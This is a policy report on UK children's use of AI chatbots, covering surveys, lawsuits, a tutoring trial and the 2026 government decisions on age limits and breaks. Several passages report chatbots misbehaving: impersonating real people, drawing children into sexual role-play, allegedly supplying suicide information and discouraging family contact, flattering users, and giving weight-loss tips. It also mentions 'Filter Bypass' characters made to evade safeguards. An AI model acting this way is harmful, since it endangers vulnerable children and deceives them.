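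Australian and American teenagers are unlikely to differ by a factor of nine. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi suggests in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that the American figure may be somewhat inflated, because some teenagers may have counted any chatbot even though the survey gave a definition. The 33 per cent who used these tools for social interaction and relationships is probably a better guide to companionship, though it is still high compared with the other surveys. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood*, which presents findings from the EU Kids Online project, also describes a smaller group who use chatbots for company or advice, often when bored or lonely. AI is not yet a main source of emotional support for most European children.

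### The research on harm

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a report by 14 British scholars on how well research can show how technology affects children. They searched for systematic reviews, which gather and grade all the studies on a question. They found seven usable reviews, only one of high quality, and none on how time spent with AI chat apps affects adolescents' mental health.

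A search for reviews can miss recent individual studies, and time spent is a crude measure of a conversation. But the question is hard to answer even for social media, which researchers have studied for much longer. The scholars found a small, consistent link between heavier social media use and poorer mental health, but could not establish which caused the other. They found no experiment that tested whether healthy adolescents felt better after cutting back on social media. Eva Telzer, an American psychologist who leads several studies of young people and AI, told CBS News that researchers were "struck by how quickly this blew up".

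The scholars also distinguish severe harm to individual children from the average effect on all children. A chatbot could contribute to one child's death even if studies find no measurable effect on the average user.

In Britain's main survey of online harm, Ofcom found that 73 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. Its report covers only user-to-user services, so the figure cannot show how often chatbots write something harmful to a child in private.

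### Sexual content

Most of the evidence on sexual content comes from tests and surveys. For its July 2025 report, Internet Matters used two simulated child users to test ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and character.ai. Robb reports that Common Sense Media found Meta AI promoting harmful content, pretending to be real people and helping teenagers plan dangerous activities. Such tests can prove that a product will give a child a bad answer, which is what a regulator needs to know about its safeguards, but they can't show how many children get such answers, because the testers choose the questions. Companies also update their models often, so results from 2025 may not describe the chatbots that children use now.

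Surveys come closer to measuring real experience, but their categories are often broad. In the Australian study, 20 per cent of users had interactions that eSafety classed as potentially inappropriate or harmful. That category covers more than sexual content and includes interactions that may not have led to any harm.

Findings also differ on how much young people worry about romantic chatbots. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*, the psychologist Madeline Reinecke reports that the adolescents who worked with her team considered AI romance potentially harmful but unlikely. They were more concerned about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that only sound expert, and losing skills. But DSIT's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), a summary of research by the polling company Savanta, lists chatbots that act like a romantic partner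 or close friend among young people's biggest worries. Both findings could be true if young people think the danger is rare but serious. Savanta also put friends and partners in the same category, and many more children have probably treated a chatbot as a friend than as a girlfriend.

Sexual images of real children, the subject of the Grok scandal, are a different problem. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) describes a survey of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17, which the company Opinium carried out in November 2025. According to the *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026), 60 per cent worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. Keeping under-16s off chatbots might stop some of them from making such pictures of classmates, but it would not stop adults.

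### Self-harm and suicide

Two American lawsuits have shaped the debate about whether chatbots encourage suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. CBS News reported that he had developed an emotional attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, alleging that its product had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and had not responded properly when he spoke of killing himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

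The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They say their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. No court had ruled by then on what caused his death.

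Unlike surveys, cases like these provide a record of what the chatbot wrote to a particular child over weeks or months. That record can show that safeguards failed, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without the chatbot, and a complaint presents only one side. The Raine case matters for policy even if a court never settles the cause, because ChatGPT is a general assistant, which the boy first used for schoolwork. A rule that covered only companion chatbots would not have applied to ChatGPT.

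Distress is common enough among teenagers that many of those at risk will be using chatbots anyway. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 14 per cent had self-harmed in the past year and 12 per cent had thought about ending their lives. Among victims of serious violence, 38 per cent had used chatbots for mental health support, as had 44 per cent of those who had committed it, compared with 23 per cent of other teenagers. Some of the most troubled children are therefore among those most likely to ask a chatbot for help. The more likely explanation is that troubled children go looking for support, and the survey doesn't show that chatbots made them troubled.

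### Health advice

Ofcom interviewed an older child who had noticed blood in their urine and asked ChatGPT about it because asking an adult was too embarrassing. ChatGPT suggested kidney stones as one possible cause and advised seeking medical help if the colour had not cleared in 24 to 48 hours. The child called the answer "really helpful", but it was not cautious enough, because the NHS advises people to see a GP about blood in their urine even if it happens only once. Still, a child who would otherwise have told nobody received some advice to see a doctor.

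Most of the children in that study accepted AI answers without checking them, as they did with ordinary search results. Angus trusted Google's summaries because he thought a multibillion-dollar company wouldn't risk its reputation on inaccurate ones.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots fail to refer people to professional mental health care. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes an American survey by Surgo Health, which found that when young people consulted chatbots because they were struggling, the chatbots failed to suggest professional help 41 per cent of the time. One user told the researchers, "It just tells me what I want to hear." In the same survey, about half of the young people who used AI for mental health support felt neutral to negative about it, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Those who used it in place of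 a therapist were especially dissatisfied. The figures are self-reported, and not everyone who feels low needs professional help.

### Emotional dependence

Concern about dependence on chatbots rests mainly on children's own accounts. Internet Matters' full report (July 2025) found that 15 per cent of children who had used chatbots said they would rather talk to one than to a real person. Among vulnerable children who used chatbots, 16 per cent said they wanted a friend, and half said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Internet Matters' later wellbeing report defines vulnerable children as those who receive special educational support or have a health condition that needs professional help.

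Common Sense Media found that about a third of the American teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something serious with one instead of a person. But 80 per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. This suggests that a minority of children are attached to chatbots, and that vulnerable children deserve particular attention.

These surveys don't show whether chatbots make children lonelier. Lonely children have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so a survey would find a link between loneliness and chatbot use even if chatbots did no harm, or helped a little. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to follow the same children over time, or give some of them a less humanlike chatbot and compare the results. The DSIT scholars recommended randomised trials and studies of natural experiments, such as changes in policy. They also suggested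 that regulators might require companies to share relevant data from the experiments they already run on their products.

### Lost learning

Amira avoided the thinking her homework was meant to make her do, which is the simplest example of the worry about learning. Young people in the Savanta research shared that worry. But a habit of copying answers does not prove lasting damage, and Taylor may well have learned something from the way she used AI.

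In 2025 Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised maths with their books and notes, some with an AI tutor much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher.

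Then all of them sat an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without one, while those who had used the hint-giving version did not score significantly lower. So a chatbot can harm children's learning even when it improves their homework, and much of the harm depends on how the company or school sets it up. The trial covered one subject at one school, used a model from 2023 and can't show the effects of years of use. It is stronger evidence for restricting how chatbots help children with schoolwork than for banning them.

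### Benefits

The evidence of benefit, like most of the evidence of harm, is limited because it consists mainly of what children say about themselves. In the Safer Internet Day survey, 73 per cent found AI helpful for revising and studying, but that doesn't prove their marks improved. Young people in the Savanta research valued quick answers, creative help and the chance to ask questions that would embarrass them in class. That research is unusually large. Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online* (2026) reports a main sample of 9,017 people aged 10 to 21, surveyed between 30 March and 20 May 2026 and weighted to match the UK population.

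Young people have mixed views on turning to AI for emotional support. In the Safer Internet Day survey, 41 per cent thought AI could be a great source of emotional support, and 45 per cent worried about people their age getting very close to AI, as if it were a friend. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Friend or foe*, which draws on work with people aged 14 to 24 in the UK, some young people described using ordinary chatbots to talk about things on their minds.

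The alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 53 per cent of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition were getting no professional support, as were 71 per cent of those who suspected they had one. The fund's chief executive, Jon Yates, concluded that these children "need a human not a bot". That is a strong argument for providing more counsellors, but a weaker one for taking chatbots away before those counsellors are in place.

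In *Beyond the headlines*, published on 12 June 2026, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser wrote that AI companions could support wellbeing and emotional regulation. The article cites two 2025 papers, a review of research on romantic AI companions and a study of how people perceive chatbots as social companions. Neither title mentions children. The adviser also wrote that there was too little research on either the benefits or the harms of children's lives online, but thought the government should act anyway because some harms were real and could not be ignored.

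### Does the risk fall at 16?

None of the surveys compares how chatbots harm 15-year-olds with how they harm 16-year-olds. The Youth Endowment Fund reports on ages 13 to 17 together, and the main results from McBain and colleagues cover ages 12 to 21. Internet Matters' latest sample stops at 16.

The available age patterns don't suggest a sudden drop in risk. Ofcom found that 16- and 17-year-olds were more likely than children in general to have used AI. According to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, younger Australian children were more likely to use AI for fun, out of curiosity or to chat, while teenagers increasingly asked it about physical and mental health. Older children may judge the answers better, but they also ask questions where a bad answer could do more damage. Scepticism doesn't always increase with age either. In Ofcom's interviews, Caleb, 9, said AI makes mistakes,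 which he had heard from a teacher, while Angus, 13, trusted it.

The two lawsuits don't support a line at 16 either. A ban on under-16s would have covered Sewell Setzer, who was 14, but Adam Raine was 16 and could still have used ChatGPT.

Reinecke raises a different objection, to the age limit of 18 that the government chose for romantic chatbots in June. British 16-year-olds can consent to sex and to their own medical treatment, and Reinecke sees no conclusive evidence that romantic conversation with an AI is riskier than what society already trusts them to handle. This argument supports treating 16-year-olds consistently, but it doesn't establish that such chatbots are safe at 16 or dangerous at 15.

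A government could still choose 16 to match the age limit for social media, since a single age is easier for parents to remember and for companies to apply. That choice would rest on convenience and a judgement about maturity, because research has not found a threshold at 16. Researchers could also use an age limit as the kind of natural experiment the DSIT scholars wanted, if they measured how children were doing before it began. The UK Government said in July that the Wellcome Trust would fund independent studies of how the social media ban affects young people's mental health.

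## Should under-16s be banned from chatbots or given restricted ones?

Most of the named charities, researchers and companies want chatbots that behave differently with children, and only a minority of organisations have asked for a ban on all chatbots for under-16s. The arguments for a ban are better than this limited support suggests, but they are much stronger for companion chatbots than for the general assistants that children use for schoolwork.

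### The options

In its March consultation, the UK Government named three measures that might suit chatbots: minimum ages, restrictions on features, and time limits. It also asked which chatbots each measure should cover, so a minimum age could apply to all chatbots or only to companion chatbots. The list did not include content filters or parental consent, though some respondents asked for limits on sensitive subjects. The consultation dealt with the age of digital consent and parental controls separately from chatbots.

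The effects would differ a great deal between a 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework and a 14-year-old who confides in a companion app.

| Option | The child doing homework | The child confiding in a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 16 for all chatbots | Loses ChatGPT, unless the rule exempts educational tools | Loses the companion, or finds one that ignores the rule |
| Minimum age for companions only | Notices nothing | Loses the companion, but can still confide in a general assistant |
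| Risky features switched off | Keeps the help, perhaps without memory of earlier sessions | Keeps a chatbot that no longer acts as a friend or partner |
| Content filters | Meets an occasional refusal, say in biology or history | Can't have sexual conversations, but may stay attached |
| Time limits | May run out of time halfway through an essay | Talks for less time, or not at night |
| Parental consent | Probably gets it | Has to tell a parent about the companion, or hide it |

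A minimum age for companion chatbots would not stop a lonely child from confiding in ChatGPT. Restricting features avoids this problem because the restrictions apply to what a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it. In its response to the consultation, Internet Matters (2026) proposed restricting several features for children, including romantic or sexual role-play, imitation of friendship, personalised advice on sensitive subjects, and memory between sessions.

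Some of these features also have good uses. A maths tutor is better if it remembers that a pupil struggles with fractions, but a companion that remembers a child's secrets may be harder to give up. A regulator might want to allow memory in tutors and forbid it in companions, but would still have to decide which products are companions.

The Department for Education's safety standards for AI products sold to schools come close to specifying a restricted chatbot. Under the standards, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), developers should not imply that a product has emotions or cultivate personal relationships with pupils. They should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand", and are encouraged to include messages that direct pupils back to a classmate or teacher. A chatbot built this way could still explain photosynthesis. But a child who used a chatbot as a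 companion would lose some of its comfort along with most of the appeal that the restrictions are meant to remove.

Filters are a narrower measure than a ban, and they don't catch everything. The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI* describes tests by Internet Matters in which a Character.AI chatbot gave weight-loss tips before a filter stopped it. The testers also found user-made characters on the site called "Filter Bypass". Even a perfect filter would not stop a child from spending six hours a day with a chatbot that says only kind and harmless things.

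Some evidence on time limits comes from social media. The UK government asked more than 300 families to try one of three measures for four weeks: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, removal of the apps, or a curfew from 9pm to 7am. In its July response, the government said that the teenagers, aged 13 to 17, generally reported better sleep and concentration, and that families found the curfew the most workable. Some teenagers tried to get round the restrictions. In a Danish study of 269 teenagers, which the consultation also cited, adding a six-second pause before an app opened, and a question about how long they meant to stay, cut use by about a third.

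A pause like that interrupts an idle habit, but it seems less likely to deter a child who is upset and wants to talk. A strict limit could end a conversation when the child most needs it, so any time limit on companions would need a way to pass a child in distress to a helpline or another person.

Requiring parental consent has a similar problem. Internet Matters found that some children take questions to chatbots because they are embarrassed or reluctant to ask an adult, and these children may go without an answer rather than ask for permission. Consent is least useful to children whose parents are the source of their problems. Demarco's *Beyond a ban* (2026), a Save the Children blog post mainly about social media, warns against giving parents an "impossible responsibility", especially where families are poor or homes are unsafe.

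### The case for a ban

One argument for a ban is its simplicity. A parent can explain "no chatbots until you're 16" in one sentence, and Ofcom could enforce the rule by checking who uses a service, without judging what the chatbot says to them.

Most chatbots already set a minimum age of 13, yet The Decoder reports that 58 per cent of 9- to 12-year-olds said they used them. A legal limit with proper age checks would surely work better than terms of use, but it would require a definition of a chatbot. The government's consultation defines one as an AI system that can hold human-like conversations in ordinary language, whether it stands alone or is part of another service. That includes the assistant on a bank's website. A ban would need exemptions for assistants like that, for school tutors and probably for language-learning apps, which would make the rule much more complicated.

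Precaution is a better argument. Nobody knows what several years of talking to a sympathetic machine does to a child, and a government can lift a ban more easily than it can repair the damage if the machine turns out to be harmful. Many members of the public seem to reason this way. According to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026), around half of those who answered a written question about which chatbot functions should have age limits wanted limits on all of them. (An AI tool sorted the written answers into themes and officials checked them, so "around half" means somewhere between 46 and 55 per cent.)

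A precautionary approach also has to consider what children would lose under a ban. Twelve per cent of children who use chatbots told Internet Matters that they do so because they have no one else to speak to. A ban might protect these children or leave them with nobody, and research doesn't yet show which.

Precaution is therefore most persuasive where children would lose little from a ban. In Savanta's representative survey for DSIT, 47 per cent of parents named help with homework or learning among the three main benefits of chatbots, and only 6 per cent named having someone to talk to. More young people aged 16 to 21 chose the latter, at 22 per cent, but it was still well down their list. Most families would apparently lose little if companion chatbots disappeared, though the minority who rely on them might lose a lot.

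The most disturbing evidence submitted to the government also concerned companion chatbots. One organisation tested 59 companion platforms and reported that half displayed sexualised content on the first page with no age check. The Internet Watch Foundation said that chatbots which steer children towards sexual conversation can resemble grooming. The NSPCC submitted an account, based on a 13-year-old girl who had contacted Childline, in which sexual role-play with an AI character felt "more real" than the explicit material she had seen elsewhere online. The Royal College of Psychiatrists said that systems which seem authoritative, human or emotionally responsive pose particular risks to children. This evidence supports keeping children away from certain products and kinds of chatbot behaviour, but it gives no reason to stop a 15-year-old from asking a chatbot for help with maths.

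Supporters of a ban can also argue that it would put pressure on companies. A firm barred from serving under-16s loses customers it hoped to keep for decades, which gives it a reason to build something safe enough to win them back. But in the University of Oxford comment on the government's June plans, the psychologist Madeline Reinecke argues that bans and age gates may take choices away from young people without giving developers any incentive to improve their designs. A company has little reason to build anything for children who are officially banned, and those who get past the ban end up using the adult version.

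Which of them is right depends on whether companies could serve under-16s again by offering a restricted chatbot. The consultation asked whether to exempt services that provide special versions for children or teenagers. A ban with that exemption would give companies a clear incentive to build such versions, and it may be the best kind of ban available. It would also amount to a licensing scheme for restricted chatbots, so its supporters would have accepted much of the argument for controls.

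### What parents and young people want

Parental demand was the argument for a social media ban that ministers found hardest to ignore. Nine in ten parents who answered the consultation wanted one. The figures on parents' support for a chatbot ban are less clear.

The full consultation questionnaire drew 24,534 responses, and 20,932 people answered the question of whether chatbots should have minimum age restrictions. Of these, 35 per cent wanted only a minimum age, 30 per cent wanted both a minimum age and limits on features, 11 per cent wanted only limits on features, and 19 per cent wanted neither. About two-thirds supported a minimum age of some kind, but the question did not specify an age, so they did not necessarily want it set at 16.

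In Internet Matters' regular poll of parents, 74 per cent wanted a minimum age of 13 or above for chatbots. That figure includes 27 per cent who chose 16 or 17 and 10 per cent who thought no child should have access, so a little over a third of parents would keep every under-16 off chatbots. About as many would be satisfied with a limit of 13, 14 or 15, and most of the companies already claim to require users to be at least 13.

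The best-known chatbot figure from the consultation is that 80 per cent of respondents saw particular risk in chatbots that mimic friendship. The question asked which features were "most risky" for children, and 16,864 of the 21,013 people who answered ticked friendship. Respondents could tick as many features as they liked, and many ticked most of the list. Romantic relationships and false or misleading answers each got 82 per cent, and the least chosen of the named features, the ability to remember earlier conversations, got 54 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that imitation of friendship worried most of these respondents, but it doesn't show that they thought it worse than the other features or wanted to ban the chatbots that do it.

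Parents in Savanta's survey could choose only three risks. Romantic relationships came first with 46 per cent, and 34 per cent chose friendship. The 34 per cent can't be compared with the 80 per cent from the survey that allowed twelve choices, because people who can pick only three items will choose each one less often.

The consultation also differs from a poll because it heard from whoever decided to reply. A polling company chooses a sample to resemble the population, then weights the answers to correct for any group it has missed. People who reply to consultations tend to care more about the subject and to know how to deal with government, and DSIT says families from poorer backgrounds were under-represented in this one. Collecting more replies doesn't solve this if they come from the same sort of people.

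DSIT put the same questions to a representative panel and to parents who volunteered responses to its consultation, so the effect of self-selection can be measured. In the panel, 42 per cent of parents of 10- to 15-year-olds agreed that the benefits of social media outweighed the risks for their child, compared with 11 per cent of parents who responded to the consultation. The gap was much smaller on chatbots, where 84 per cent of panel parents and 94 per cent of the volunteers supported minimum ages. Most parents therefore do support some age limit for chatbots, though the share is lower than the consultation responses suggest.

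The headline total of 116,211 responses to the government includes about 14,000 from people on Savanta's panels and 33,141 emails that a campaign organised using a standard text.

Wording can also make a ban look more popular than it is. 76 per cent of panel parents agreed with a minimum age of at least 16 for social media, but when Savanta asked them to rank the options, only 16 per cent put a blanket ban first, while 44 per cent put a minimum age for the riskiest functions first. If parents think about chatbots in the same way, many of the 84 per cent would be content with limits on features, which 85 per cent of them also supported.

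Panel members aged 16 to 21 were just as strict, with 83 per cent supporting minimum ages for chatbots and 90 per cent supporting limits on features. But a ban on under-16s would not affect them, and Savanta did not ask anyone younger about chatbots, so the views of the children who would lose access are the least known. At government events for people aged 10 to 18, most participants opposed an outright ban on social media and preferred limits on risky or addictive features. Chatbots often came up as a worry, particularly because of misinformation and deepfakes.

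Parliament's debate over chatbots, including the Lords vote in March, has mostly been about what they produce rather than how old their users should be.

### The case for controls

The most obvious objection to banning all chatbots is that children would lose something useful. Internet Matters was told by 47 per cent of chatbot users aged 15 to 17 that they used one for schoolwork, including revision, writing and languages. Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia, told the National Youth Agency that without a chatbot she would "struggle quite a lot" and her self-esteem would suffer. Another 15-year-old, quoted by the UK Government in its June statement, turns to AI when a maths teacher's explanation doesn't make sense. Demarco cites research on more than 6,000 British teenagers in which 65 per cent used AI for learning more than once a week, though Google commissioned the research and has an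 interest in the result.

A supporter of a ban could answer that schools can provide chatbots themselves. The Department for Education is developing AI tutoring tools, partly for disadvantaged pupils, and some consultation respondents who wanted to preserve educational use had supervised settings in mind. This answer works well for lessons, but less well for Amelia at eight in the evening, unless she can use the school's tool at home. The Turkish trial described earlier suggests that an ordinary chatbot can damage learning while one set up to give hints does not, so the educational case is stronger for a chatbot designed for pupils than for unrestricted access to the adult product.

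A second worry is the sudden change at 16. Charities, companies and some families warned of this "cliff-edge" with social media, and it applies to chatbots too. A child who had never been allowed a chatbot would get the full adult version on turning 16, which for many happens in their GCSE year. Holly Bear, a researcher in child psychiatry at Oxford, points out that an age limit on social media changes when children start using it but leaves the risks the same. The research that Demarco cites found that 52 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds always check whether information from AI is trustworthy. They may do so because they have had practice using AI, or simply because they are older.

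Ministers can make the change at 16 less abrupt without abandoning the ban. For social media, they plan protective settings that 16- and 17-year-olds will be able to switch off, and they could do the same for chatbots. Restricted chatbots also bring abrupt changes, since a rule that allows explicit role-play at 18 lifts the limit overnight. The abruptness is more a reason to design a ban carefully than to reject one.

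Opponents of a ban also fear that children would move to less safe services. The NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation have warned that age limits covering only a few popular platforms could have this effect. CMS reports that this has already happened with chatbots. When Character.AI, the largest site for talking to AI characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, several smaller developers launched services for the teenagers it had lost and advertised on social media. Such services are cheap to build and generally much less safe. CMS gives no figures for how many teenagers moved, so it is unclear whether the change harmed more children than it helped.

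The example is also awkward for supporters of controls, because Character.AI did what many of them recommend when it let teenagers keep their accounts and removed one risky feature. A child who wants a romantic chatbot may look for another one whether the law bans the whole app or only the romance. A ban on all chatbots would displace many more children, including those who only wanted help with an essay and would otherwise have had no reason to visit a disreputable site. A law would at least bind smaller developers too, provided Ofcom could reach them.

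Chatbots are also built into other products. Google puts AI-written answers above its search results, and many phones come with an AI assistant. To keep under-16s away from all of these, the government would have to make Google establish the age of everyone who searches. If it exempted built-in chatbots, a 15-year-old barred from ChatGPT could ask Google much the same question. If the government instead restricted only certain features for under-16s, adults would have to prove their age only if they wanted those features.

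The technology trade association techUK wants new duties to apply only to companion services and to exclude AI features embedded in other products. Its *Children Online* (2026) argues that a tutoring tool and a chatbot that simulates intimacy are different kinds of product, and that treating them alike would over-regulate the first and under-scrutinise the second. This exclusion is reasonable for a search summary but much less so for an AI character inside a messaging app. Some respondents told the government that chatbots embedded in such apps had brought new risks to services children were already using. A rule about features such as simulated intimacy would deal with both cases, because it could cover a companion character in a messaging app without covering search summaries.

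Internet Matters has the most detailed alternative to a ban. Its proposal would set higher minimum ages for chatbots that offer companionship, romance or characters that users can create and share, and lower ones for limited search and learning tools. Each company would have to follow a government framework or provide good evidence for choosing a different age. Chatbots would remind children that they are talking to a machine, limit long or emotionally intense conversations, and encourage children to speak to a trusted adult.

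Reinecke wants the government to prioritise restricting design features that are human-like or meant to keep users engaged in any AI system used by under-16s, whether or not it offers romance. An age limit on romantic chatbots does not address over-reliance on AI or misplaced trust in it, which worried her young co-researchers more than romance did.

Internet Matters, Reinecke and techUK all reject a general ban. Internet Matters and Reinecke think ChatGPT itself should have to behave differently with a 14-year-old, while techUK would confine the new duties to companion chatbots. Internet Matters and Reinecke have the stronger argument, because children can also form attachments to general assistants, which are the kind most children use.

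Their approach is harder to enforce, which its supporters tend to overlook. Ofcom can find out whether a service is admitting 14-year-olds much more easily than it can judge whether a chatbot has become too friendly with them. Another option is to set an age limit for dedicated companions and restrict companion-like behaviour in every other chatbot. The evidence supports that combination better than it supports a ban on all chatbots, and in June the government chose a narrower version of it, aimed at sexual content.

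### What companies and other countries have done

Elsewhere, companies and legislators have mostly restricted what chatbots may do with children, and the few attempted bans have targeted companion chatbots.

Character.AI made the most drastic change of any large company. On 29 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories, but for a child who had confided in one, the change was close to a ban.

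OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but has added restrictions. In September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, it introduced parental controls. When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The parent can set hours when the teenager can't use it, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. Either can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. In January 2026 OpenAI began applying its teenage protections to accounts that it predicted belonged to under-18s, which made the protections less dependent on parents. Children who use ChatGPT for homework lose almost nothing under this arrangement, and those who confide in it can continue with more safeguards than before.

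Australia has taken a similar approach in law. Its under-16 limit covers social media platforms that let users interact with one another, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that a child talks to alone. Companion chatbots come under separate industry codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025 and which took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes require companies to keep children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where necessary, but they don't ban under-16s from companion chatbots altogether. Companies that break the codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

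California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and doesn't set a minimum age either. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on the same day that he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the bill's aim but thought its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these tools.

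Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the American proposal closest to a ban, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would prohibit AI companions for under-18s and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. A 14-year-old could still use a general assistant for homework, but adults would have to prove their age to use the same assistant.

The effects of these changes have hardly been measured. Character.AI, OpenAI, Australia and California each applied their rules to all affected children at once, without a comparison group, so it would be hard to attribute a later rise or fall in harm to the rules. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but those counts won't show whether the referrals helped anyone.

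The closest available evidence comes from Australia's social media ban. Early data from the regulator, eSafety, show that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had access after the ban began, and that enforcement varied between platforms. techUK, which cites the data as a warning, has reason to stress this, but the regulator has also acknowledged the problem. A British chatbot ban for under-16s would probably face the same difficulty, as would a rule that switched off certain features for children, because companies would need to know which users are children to enforce either.

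## What did the government decide about children and chatbots?

The government decided against a general ban on under-16s using AI chatbots. In June 2026 it chose a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that mainly offer sexual content, and for sexual features on other chatbots. In July it promised compulsory breaks for under-18s and action on harmful mental health advice, and kept open the option of banning particular services. Starmer's ministers made these decisions, and Andy Burnham's government, which inherited them, had not turned any into regulations by early December, so no company has to follow them yet.

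| Measure | Who it affects | What the company must do | What ministers have yet to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 18 for sexual chatbots | Anyone who wants to use one | Keep out under-18s with age checks | When sexual content is a service's main purpose |
| Age limit of 18 for sexual features on other chatbots | Anyone who wants those features | Lock them until the user proves they are over 18 | Which features count |
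| Mandatory breaks | All under-18s | Interrupt use at intervals | How long, how often, and whether the chat stops |
| Action on mental health advice | Children who ask for it | Nothing new so far | The standard for advice, and what would lead to a ban |

### The June decision on sexual chatbots

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the first decisions on 15 June, in the progress statement that the schools Act required. Social media companies would have to stop serving under-16s. The government chose a much lighter rule for chatbots, under which "access to general purpose AI models will not be age gated". A 12-year-old can therefore still legally use ChatGPT or Gemini, though the companies can set their own minimum ages.

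The government said it treated chatbots differently from social media because children benefit from using chatbots. Parents and young people ranked finding information and support for learning as the two main benefits, and ministers expected the safe use of chatbots to become an increasingly important skill. Parents' opinions don't explain the difference, since over 90 per cent of those who answered the consultation supported a minimum age for chatbots, about as many as wanted the social media ban, although the chatbot question specified no age.

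The strictest rule covers what the government called "romantic companion apps", which are made for adults and can produce sexual text, images, audio or video. Under-18s will lose all access to them, and adults will have to prove their age, as they already do on pornography sites. A companion site that generates pornographic images must already check ages under the Online Safety Act, but that duty doesn't cover text-only pornography. The new limit would therefore make the most difference where a chatbot describes sex in words, as companion chatbots mostly do.

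Ministers have not settled which services the limit covers. The progress statement refers in one place to chatbots that "primarily offer sexualised content" and in another to chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Kendall's description was wider, covering chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play, as CMS (2026) reported. Only her description would stop a 15-year-old from using a chatbot that plays a boyfriend but refuses to talk about sex.

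The word "primarily" is also hard to apply, because regulators could judge a service's purpose by how the company advertises it, what the chatbot can do, or what most users do with it, and these can give different answers. A company might advertise an app for friendship while most of its customers use it for sex. The company would still have to lock the sexual features for anyone who had not proved they were an adult, but a child could keep using the app as a friend and could become attached to it.

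On general assistants, Kendall's foreword refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", but the chapter on chatbots omits the words "specifically designed". Under the foreword's narrower wording, a company that sells an adult mode must put it behind an age check, but a company whose chatbot engages in sexual role-play because a filter failed may not be breaking the rule. The government cited evidence of children encountering sexual role-play on general-purpose chatbots, which suggests it meant the wider version. Ministers also wrote that children should not be having "sexual discussions" with chatbots. They presumably did not mean a 15-year-old's question about contraception, but cautious companies may block such questions unless the regulations make that clear.

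Kendall claimed that Britain would be the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. Australia's industry codes already restricted sexual conversations between chatbots and children, so the claim is defensible only in the sense that the British plan is stricter and shuts children out of some services completely.

The UK government also published a version for children, where it said more plainly than in the main document that some chatbots, and some chatbot features designed for adults, would no longer be available to under-18s.

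### Breaks for under-18s

In June, ministers acknowledged growing evidence that emotionally manipulative design could put children at risk of serious harm, and that such design was common across the industry. They promised only to keep looking at it. On 15 July, the UK Government said in its response to the consultation that chatbots would have to introduce regular, mandatory breaks for all under-18s. It hoped these would encourage healthier habits and guard against attachment. In the consultation, 59 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 21 had wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations.

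The government has not decided how often the mandatory breaks should happen or how long they should last. It will take advice from experts, including a digital safety panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. A 30-second pause every two hours would be a minor nuisance, but half an hour off in every hour would make a chatbot almost useless for an evening's revision. Ministers also did not explain whether the conversation must stop during a break. California requires only a reminder, and a British company might argue that this is enough, although the word "mandatory" suggests a firmer requirement.

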